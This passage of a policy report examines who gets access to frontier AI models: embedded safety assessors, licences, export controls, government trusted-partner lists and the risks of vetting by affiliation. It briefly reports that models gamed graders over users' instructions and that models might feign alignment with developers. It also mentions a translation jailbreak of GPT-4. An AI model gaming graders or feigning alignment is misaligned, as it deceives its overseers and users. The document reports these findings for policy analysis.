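Critics had expected much more from Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees matter because they reveal things an evaluator would not have thought to ask about. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

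Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Having been fired, Korbak may not be neutral, but had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they would get "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for testing the company's main safety claims.

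Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to choose any, but thought the programme clearly fell short of Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem fair. The pilots give outsiders material they could not have seen a year earlier, but an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to most colleagues.

In early December, Apollo's researchers complained about the scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo considered this too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and researchers at Nightingale thought it might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

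OpenAI described the pilot more broadly, promising models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. But for the first of two stages, it offered only "selected" models and "relevant" training data, which could be read either way. EconoTimes does not report a direct answer to Meinke. It is also unclear whether OpenAI reduced the scope after announcing the pilot or read the original terms more narrowly than Apollo did. Apollo had already said that those terms did not meet its standards.

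### What the companies seem to look for

Expertise is the criterion the companies mention most readily. Anthropic wants evaluators who can assess frontier models and understand how tests go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded assessments are hard to repeat because another team cannot rerun a test on material that only the first team was allowed to see.

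Anthropic also asks that evaluators be independent, which means they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's case shows that independence can be hard to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A company that refuses such an offer has shown some independence, but it may also expect another offer. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

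Most of the chosen organisations had worked with the company before. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Apollo had tested OpenAI's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026, four months before the embedded pilot. Earlier work lets a company see whether an evaluator is competent, whether it keeps secrets, and how it responds to embarrassing findings.

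OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, but its announcement contains no similar promise about rejected staff. If OpenAI rejected a researcher, whether because of their nationality or for a better reason, the public might never know.

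Location matters because embedded staff have to work at the company's premises. A team in San Francisco can do this without moving, but one in Nairobi would have to arrange visas and housing for a six-week pilot. Small organisations may also be unable to spare anyone for that long. Neither company has mentioned location as a criterion, so the disadvantage to distant teams would be a side effect of on-site work, not evidence that the companies prefer local evaluators.

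Personal networks are the hardest influence to assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR is one of the best-known organisations in the field, so a company looking for an evaluator would hear of it even without these ties. But an equally able group without them may be less likely to come up in conversation.

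### Judging by reputation

Companies have good reasons to choose evaluators they know. An incompetent evaluator could reassure the public about a dangerous model, and a careless one could leak the material the company is trying to protect. A company cannot learn much about either risk from a short proposal. It can learn much more from an evaluator's published work and years of keeping secrets than a professor can learn from the name and university in an email.

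The chosen evaluators have also been willing to criticise their hosts. METR called Anthropic's report inadequate five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, and questioned its early warning threshold two weeks later. Apollo's joint work with OpenAI showed that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour satisfying their graders over following users' instructions, and OpenAI still invited Apollo back. This is evidence against the suspicion that the companies pick only friendly evaluators, though outsiders can't know what criticism the evaluators withheld.

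In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) fiercely argues the opposite. SE Gyges says an accountant with METR's social ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

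METR had about 35 employees, by its own count, while Anthropic had thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. SE Gyges ranks this objection last and considers METR's lack of independence the most serious. SE Gyges wrote this in mid-September, before METR's critical reviews, which weaken the charge that METR could not be a meaningful check. The reviews don't resolve the objection about dismissal, because even an evaluator with the right to publish can stay only as long as the company tolerates its criticism.

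The reputation partly comes from earlier access. Organisations that tested unreleased models in 2025 could show in 2026 that they knew how to test them and could keep a secret, while an equally capable organisation that had never received such a model could show neither. If companies keep choosing on this basis, the gap between established testers and newcomers will grow even if nobody at those companies is prejudiced against newcomers.

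New evaluators are not completely shut out. A group can build a record by studying released or open-weight models, and Goodfire and Transluce were not among the testers OpenAI named in its 2025 survey answer. But both work on subjects that OpenAI already considered important. OpenAI's first embedded assessments all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so a group that studies how chatbots treat Kiswahili speakers would have had little to offer, however good its work. By choosing the subjects, a company narrows the range of evaluators before it considers anyone's reputation.

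METR may well have been the best choice for Anthropic, but that doesn't show that Anthropic considered other organisations, and Amodei named METR in the pledge itself. Choosing a well-known evaluator for the first assessment is sensible, especially when a company has promised to start quickly. Continuing to choose the same one is harder to defend if the company never gives others a chance to earn the same trust.

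### How much the chosen evaluators see

An invitation does not determine how much an evaluator will see. METR had four quite different kinds of access in the autumn of 2026.

| METR's work | What METR could examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review of Anthropic's misalignment section | The internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
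| November assessments of AI research at Anthropic | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact anything not yet public, and removed most of the most informative evidence from one of them |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | Tools and information close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories |
| Embedded assessment at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |

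METR's reputation was much the same throughout, so it cannot explain these differences. The company, the subject and the date of the agreement all mattered. A list of organisations with "access" would record METR as successful four times but leave out most of these differences.

The same problem arises when comparing evaluators. Apollo and Transluce both have places inside OpenAI, but Apollo's pilot is more than twice as long, and their publication terms differ. These differences may simply reflect the questions each is studying. To tell whether OpenAI treats one evaluator better than another, outsiders would need to know what each asked for. Transluce has promised to publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions on them and how those decisions affected its conclusions, which would give outsiders a record of refusals as well as approvals.

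## How do licences, contracts and government rules change the comparison?

A scientist who writes "available upon request" promises the data to every reader of the paper, and some journals enforce that promise. The *Nature* journals, which published some of the papers used in the experiment with Chinese names, require authors to make data "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". A reader who doesn't get the data can complain to the chief editor, whatever the reader's nationality or employer. If the editor can't settle the matter, the journal may refer it to the author's funder or attach a public notice to the paper.

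Journals don't enforce these promises very well. In Hussey's study, authors who had promised to share their data did so no more often than authors who had promised nothing. But a student who gets no reply can at least point to the promise in the paper and the journal's rule, while a researcher ignored by an AI company usually has no promise or rule to point to.

### What AI developers have promised

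AI companies have made several public commitments about outside testing, mostly to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as academics help assess the risks of their models, so a company could keep the promise by saying that no outsiders do. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Even a strict audit wouldn't give access to researchers other than the auditor.

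Anthropic and OpenAI made a more specific promise, to give the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, these agreements included no provision for informing the public about the tests.

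The nearest equivalent to a data availability statement is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to publish their criteria for assessing applications. Each company still decides who meets its criteria. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, but only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models. A rejected evaluator can't use the code to make the company reconsider.

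### What successful requesters agree to

Access usually comes with conditions. PhysioNet, a website that distributes medical data, makes users of its restricted datasets promise not to identify patients or share their access with anyone. Users must also release the code behind any paper they publish from the data. Many other data holders want the researcher's institution to sign the agreement, so they can hold an organisation responsible for a leak. An independent researcher has no institution to sign, and may not get access even if the holder doesn't care about prestige.

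The terms for using a model through an API restrict different things. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 prohibit using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also prohibit trying to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what many red-teamers do.

Open-weight licences vary widely. The Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model". A researcher could study Llama 2's mistakes but couldn't use its answers to train a safer model from another family. Meta dropped this restriction with Llama 3.1 but required the names of models improved this way to start with "Llama". OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions.

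| Agreement | Limits on research | Limits on publication | Limits on passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet's data use agreement | No attempts to identify patients | Authors must release their code | No sharing of access |
| OpenAI's 2024 terms of use | No competing models and no bypassing of safeguards | No prior approval of findings | The model stays with OpenAI |
| Llama 2 licence | No improving other language models | No prior approval of findings | Recipients must get a copy of the licence |
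| Apache 2.0 licence | None | None | Recipients must get the licence and notices |
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts with assessors | Only the agreed tests | OpenAI reviews and approves | Results from unreleased models stay confidential |

The assessors in the last row saw the most sensitive material and had the least freedom to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened some of these conditions for embedded assessors, but both companies keep the right to redact. A scientist who emails a dataset to a student rarely has this kind of control over what the student writes.

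If a user breaks its terms, OpenAI can close their account within minutes. Meta would have to find the person who broke its licence and perhaps sue them, and the model would keep working in the meantime.

### Countries and owners

Some rules exclude people because of where they live or who owns their employer. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where they offer their API, and in 2025 neither list included China, Russia or Iran. US sanctions, which forbid most business with Iran, explain part of this. No general US law stopped American companies from selling chatbot access to people in China, so the companies chose to exclude China themselves, though they had security reasons for doing so.

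In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover ownership as well as location. It barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. A Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore could no longer use Claude, even though Singapore was a supported region, but a Chinese citizen at a Singaporean university still could.

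The US government has suspended a similar rule. Exporters need a licence to send certain goods or technology to foreign organisations on the US Entity List, which include some Chinese universities. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended this requirement to any organisation at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended this change as part of a trade deal with China, according to International Trade Insights (2025), a legal blog. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, under *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued by the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

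Anthropic's ownership rule covers far more organisations than the suspended rule, because it applies to any whose owners come from a region the company excludes, even if those owners aren't on a list. When Anthropic turns away an organisation on that basis, the decision may be lawful and consistent, but the company can't say that US law required it.

### Export controls on model weights

As of December 2026, no US export classification specifically covers AI model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, in a regulation called the AI Diffusion Rule. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains that this meant closed-weight models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

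The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect that day, formally removed it and confirmed that it had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this also removed the classification for model weights.

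The repeal changed little for researchers, since the companies weren't giving out the weights of their leading models anyway. Export law may have given the companies another reason to refuse before the repeal, but it can't explain refusals to Americans working in the US.

The November regulation focuses on computing power. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that supply a lot of computing to organisations that are based, or have their ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so one academic's experiments would fall far below it.

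Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because US officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports. A university in São Paulo can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, but it might struggle to run the model because it may have to wait for a licence to get its own chips. An American company's office in the same city would not have to wait for one.

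### A ban on foreign nationals

The government can also restrict a model without a general rule. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after unveiling them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". The department cited national security. Including foreigners inside the country is consistent with US export law, which has long treated the release of controlled technology to them as an export.

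The order banned access by foreigners, but Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't tell which customers were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, advises developers to consider whether they need ways to assess their users' nationality.

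The order applied equally to all foreigners. It covered the fictional James Whitfield, from England, and Karl Wagner, from Germany, as much as Kabelo Molefe, but not an American called Yadan Xing. A company that guessed nationality from names would therefore make serious mistakes. Such careless enforcement could have added the kind of bias found in the experiments with scientists, where Whitfield and Wagner were the favoured senders.

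Some experts doubted that the ban did any good. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, foreigners lost a useful model but could still get the abilities that worried the government.

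On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### From company partners to government approval

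Before the ban, the companies had restricted some models themselves. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that criminals could use it as a weapon. It gave a few partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws first. OpenAI formed a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. The companies chose the members, who often included large customers. These programmes served defenders of computer systems, and researchers who wanted to study a model's safety had no obvious way to get access.

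In late June, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. It did not at first name the roughly 20 customers. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight.

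On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government was taking over such decisions more generally. That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which officials and companies would find and fix software flaws together. An anonymous source said that, through Gold Eagle, the White House would approve which companies could use new models. Future releases to partners would need explicit government approval, which left Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

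A White House official, however, told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, that companies can choose whether to take part in meetings and tests, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the anonymous account is more convincing, because OpenAI had publicly described the same arrangement. The evidence for a permanent system is weaker. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) states that both companies' partner lists now need government approval, but it is repeating CNBC's report, so it isn't a second confirmation. Both sides may also have been partly right. A company can be legally free to refuse a request and still feel unable to, especially two weeks after the government forced its main rival to take two models offline.

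### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The official arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
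2. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for AI models. It also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, so a company left off the list can't use the order to demand a place. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this voluntary system with the June demand that Anthropic suspend access, and suggests Congress consider how the two fit together.

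The order doesn't explain what makes a partner trustworthy. It says that organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with cybersecurity, including access to these models where appropriate. Only one of its instructions mentions researchers, and it tells agencies to share their assessments of models with researchers "as appropriate". A safety researcher might qualify as a trusted partner, but nothing in the order suggests how.

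The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and reports that people outside the administration are confused about the programme. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) confirmed there were still no public criteria, and proposed that the government publish some based on what an organisation does. The federation also objected that one agency director both sets the threshold for covered models and judges whether a model has crossed it, with no outside check.

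In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that large companies had seen the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models, while developers of open-source AI had mostly been left out. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, so secrecy favours established firms even if officials later apply the rules evenly.

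This is informal gatekeeping by a government. Like a professor who ignores a student's email, the government has no published criteria. The student can write to another professor, but a company that the US government leaves out can't get early access from either OpenAI or Anthropic if both are following the same list.

### The UK institute loses its turn

In September 2026, the dispute reached the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the few outside organisations that regularly tested unreleased models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wanted American officials to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models first "because they're American companies". Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in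 a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

Reports differ on how much choice the companies had. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a request not to share models before release, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls it an order. If it was a request, Anthropic made its own decision under political pressure and shares responsibility for it, whereas an order would mean that Anthropic was only carrying out the government's decision.

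On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that companies could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with Washington. Butcher, citing the same newspaper, adds that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately, and that the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

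The institute lost access despite its expertise because the objection was to its country. It regained access after a minister intervened, a form of appeal that few people have. Kenya's institute, which belongs to the same international network, might have had much less success with Washington. An independent researcher in London would have had no minister to lobby for them.

### Lawful rules and biased decisions

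When a rule excludes an applicant, the reviewer may have nothing to decide, because a government or company made the choice when it wrote the rule. A discretionary decision is biased when the reviewer could have approved the request but refused it because of who sent it.

| Why the applicant gets no access | Who had a choice | Kind of complaint |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions forbid the company to serve them | The government | Criticism of the law |
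| They live in a country the company has chosen not to serve | The company, when it wrote its list | Criticism of company policy |
| A Chinese company owns most of their employer | The company, when it wrote its ownership rule | Criticism of company policy |
| They were a foreign national during the June ban | The government | Criticism of the order |
| A reviewer distrusts their Chinese name | The reviewer | Bias |
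| A reviewer prefers a famous university to an equally good applicant elsewhere | The reviewer | Bias |

The first four are still unequal treatment, and the rules behind them may be justified or far too broad. A country list that excludes a military laboratory in Shanghai also excludes a safety researcher there. But people can challenge a published rule, and they know who is responsible for it.

Reviewers can also use rules to excuse bias. Suppose a reviewer rejects a Chinese citizen at Carnegie Mellon and cites export controls, although the company serves the US and no order covers the model. The reviewer has chosen to reject the applicant because of nationality but presented the choice as a legal requirement. Such excess caution is plausible after the events of June, when a company could lose two products overnight, but none of the reports about Glasswing, Daybreak or the researcher programmes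 documents a case.

The trusted partner list doesn't fit into the table because outsiders can't tell whether officials are following rules or deciding case by case. To judge whether officials had favoured large or friendly companies, outsiders would need a complete list of the 20 or so customers who first got GPT-5.6 Sol, and would also need to know who had asked and been turned down, and what the officials were looking for.

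## Do the security stakes justify judging requesters by who they are?

Security risks can justify checking who a requester is and, for the most dangerous material, refusing people who are almost certainly harmless. They are a much weaker reason to trust a requester more because of their name or university. How much a gatekeeper needs to know about a requester depends on how much damage giving access to the wrong person could do, and on whether anyone could limit that damage afterwards.

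### What a wrong grant can cost

A professor who sends personal data to the wrong person endangers the people in the dataset. The recipient might identify them, or lose the files to someone who does. The professor can't get the files back, so the harm may be permanent, but it would affect few people outside the dataset.

Giving the wrong person API access can hurt far more people than giving them research data, for instance if they use the model to find flaws in hospital software. But the developer can watch for this and close the account. Closing it doesn't erase what the user has already learned, so it helps more against a criminal who needs the model for months than against one who needs a single answer.

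The danger of sharing test results depends on what they reveal. A transcript that shows how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the weakness. If it also contains a working method for making a virus more dangerous, that method remains useful after the fix.

A developer that shares a frontier model's weights with the wrong person can do very little about it afterwards, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked. The copy keeps working, with or without its safeguards, and people may find dangerous uses that nobody knew about when the developer shared it. But time reduces some of the harm. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, a leaked copy will soon give criminals little that they couldn't download anyway.

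A developer that refuses to share a model's weights can still share them later, but it can't take them back once they are shared. This is a reason to demand more evidence before releasing weights than before opening an account, even when the two seem equally risky. With an account, the developer can start with limited access, see what the researcher does and then allow more.

### Weighing the benefit against the risk

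A gatekeeper should grant a request when its expected benefit, B, is greater than p × H, where p is the chance that the requester misuses what they get and H is the harm if they do. B and H include only the benefit and harm that granting the request would add, so H is small if the requester could do the same damage with a model that anyone can download.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that H is 50,000 times B and that some trait, such as having no affiliation, raises p from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000.

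| Requester | Chance of misuse | Expected harm without monitoring | Expected harm if monitoring cuts H a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trait | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 B (grant) | 0.005 B (grant) |
| With the trait | 3 in 100,000 | 1.5 B (refuse) | 0.015 B (grant) |

Without monitoring, the trait is enough to change the decision from granting access to refusing it, even though 99,997 in 100,000 requesters who have it are harmless. Granting access to 100,000 such requesters would produce 100,000 B of benefit but 150,000 B of expected harm. When the possible harm is large enough, a gatekeeper can reasonably refuse someone who is very unlikely to cause it.

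Monitoring can make the trait matter less to the decision. Suppose that someone who misuses a model does the same amount of damage every day until the developer closes the account. Closing it after three days instead of 300 divides H by 100, so the trait would affect the decision only if it raised the chance of misuse above 1 in 500. Monitoring helps far less against harm that happens all at once, and it doesn't help at all once a recipient has a private copy of the weights.

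The example also assumes that the gatekeeper knows the trait triples the risk, which would be nearly impossible to measure. If a company admitted 100,000 people with the trait and 100,000 without it, it would expect three cases of misuse in the first group and one in the second. Chance would produce at least as many cases in the safer group more than one time in five. OpenAI received about 13,000 applications in the first round of its programme for academics. At these rates, a group of that size would probably contain nobody who misused the model. A company that applies the rule to rare catastrophes is therefore guessing at p, and its guess may reflect prejudice.

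The benefit also varies between requesters. If someone with the trait has a project worth 2 B rather than B, the expected harm of 1.5 B no longer justifies a refusal, even without monitoring. A company that judges requests mainly by who is asking could turn away some of its most useful testers.

The rule also leaves out fairness, because it adds up benefits and harms regardless of who they affect. The 99,997 harmless people lose access because of what three others would do, and if every company relies on the same trait, none will give them access.

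### The case for using affiliation

An institution can take responsibility for a researcher. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme loosens its models' safeguards for computer security work. Organisations that join must promise to cover outsiders' claims if anyone uses their credentials in breach of the terms, without the usual limits on their liability. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to make such a promise. A university that has to pay for misuse has a reason to choose carefully who gets the credentials. An independent researcher could make the same promise but probably couldn't pay a large claim, though most universities couldn't pay for a catastrophe either.

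Institutions also know things about their researchers that an AI company doesn't. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to AI that could help people make biological weapons, points out that institutions already vet researchers through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review. A developer that relies on this vetting doesn't have to guess a stranger's intentions from conversations with a model.

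The proposal combines affiliation checks with monitoring. Its first tier establishes who the researcher is and which institution is accountable for them, and the other two screen the model's output and look for suspicious patterns of use. Monitoring is needed because identity checks alone would miss misuse that develops gradually. The identity checks let the developer and the police trace misuse to a person and an institution, which monitoring alone wouldn't allow.

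Security is another reason to consider a researcher's institution, because even an honest researcher can lose sensitive files, and files are safer on a laboratory's secure computers than on a laptop in a shared flat. But a developer can ask directly how secure the researcher's computers are. It can also keep the files itself, as it would under GovAI's proposal for embedded assessors, which makes the security of the researcher's usual workplace much less important.

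The country where a requester works matters most when the developer would be handing over a copy of the model. China's National Intelligence Law, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A developer that sent weights to a laboratory in Shanghai would have to consider that the state might demand them, however honest the staff were. This argument applies to everyone who works there, whatever their name or ethnicity, but not to a Chinese researcher in Pittsburgh whose employer keeps the files. It is much weaker for API access, because the laboratory would receive only the model's answers.

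None of these arguments favours famous universities. The University of Wolverhampton can sign a contract, confirm that someone works there and run an ethics committee just as Exeter can. If a company prefers Exeter for security reasons, it needs evidence that Exeter's checks or computers are better, and a place in the world rankings isn't evidence of that.

### How well does affiliation predict misuse?

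Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the report's case studies involve researchers who used Claude for advanced biology that could have helped someone develop weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

In May, one scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus, which can cause months of severe pain. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, this kind of research, known as gain of function, can lead to vaccines but also to more dangerous viruses. Anthropic banned the accounts but didn't name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. The company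 wrote that the people involved "are working scientists" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*) and did not claim that they intended harm.

A job in science therefore doesn't rule out dangerous work. The cases don't show that scientists are riskier than other people, since few others would know how to use such advanced help. Anthropic withheld where these scientists worked, so we can't tell how many of them would have passed an affiliation check.

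The cases also don't show whether people in blocked regions are more likely to misuse Claude. According to The New York Times, the scientists had got around the controls meant to keep people in those regions from using the model, and had disguised the purpose of their research. But anyone there has to get around the controls to use Claude at all, including a student who wants help with homework, and Anthropic hasn't published how many harmless users did so. The cases do show that the regional block failed to keep these scientists out.

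Anthropic found that, with one exception, the misuse in these cases did not involve its Fable or Mythos-class models. This is consistent with safeguards and vetting working, but there was also less opportunity to misuse these models, because Anthropic had restricted the Mythos models to a small group and released Fable only in June.

Insiders are a more basic problem for any system that trusts institutions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in one of the most closely supervised workplaces in biology and had access to the material because his employer trusted him. An affiliation check would not have caught him, though one case can't establish how often insiders misuse their access.

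A criminal can also steal a trusted person's account. OpenAI now requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to sign in with a physical security key, which holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The key makes remote theft much harder, but it can't stop a member from misusing their access or lending the key to someone else.

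Critics of affiliation rules also argue that the people these rules exclude would find different faults. Automated scoring had trouble with Kiswahili in the government institutes' joint tests, which suggests that people who know the language have something to add. But in 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by using Google Translate to put them into languages such as Zulu. Testers at a prestigious American university could therefore find at least one fault of this kind without speaking the language. A proper comparison would give affiliated and unaffiliated testers the same model and count the faults that only one group found.

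### What the identity checks verify

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work, such as testing a network they own. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, the kind banks use to verify clients' identities. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and extra account security, including a physical key.

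In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks individual applicants, who apply separately from organisations, for identification and details of their professional use, and asks whether they work for a government. It says these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and combines them with its other safeguards.

OpenAI relies more on organisations for its more specialised models. Approved individuals get fewer refusals from general models such as GPT-6 Sol. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a person must belong to an organisation that OpenAI has approved for that model, and API requests must come from an internet address on an approved list. This resembles Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestion that affiliation matters more when sharing a dataset carries more risk. However, OpenAI also adds technical controls as the stakes rise, which a professor handling data requests by email can't do.

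Anthropic offers its most capable model for cybersecurity and biology, Mythos 5.2, only to organisations vetted through its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is more widely available but has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. The vetting therefore determines who may use the model with fewer safeguards, and B and H in the rule refer only to the extra help this allows.

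Safeguards that judge the question instead of the person can stop harmless work. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that an update to Fable 5 made it pass about 85% fewer harmless biology questions to a weaker model. Questions about virology and drug design still went to the weaker model, whoever asked them. A vetting programme can spare legitimate biologists this problem, but only if it accepts them.

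Anthropic also limits the risk after approval. Lavinda found that access through the Life Sciences Verification Program lasts a year at the standard level and about six months for high-risk work, so the company can reconsider at each renewal. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some cybersecurity customers already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data, and they can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until the company introduces a new form of monitoring. Anthropic therefore relies more on trust in these customers and less on stored records.

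### Who cannot pass

Some people fail to get access for reasons unrelated to how they would use a model. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 who applies to Daybreak as an individual, and it doesn't offer the programme in every region. A 17-year-old who is good at finding software flaws has to wait, as does an experienced researcher in an unsupported country. Others can't afford the subscription and the key.

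Document requirements cause problems too. OpenAI's *API organization verification* lists reasons a separate check on API customers can fail, including an expired or damaged document, one not issued by a government, and a photo that doesn't match the applicant's selfie. Anthropic asks some Claude users for a physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie, according to *Claude may require identity verification in some cases*, a post on a privacy forum. A refugee whose passport has expired may have no way to prove who they are.

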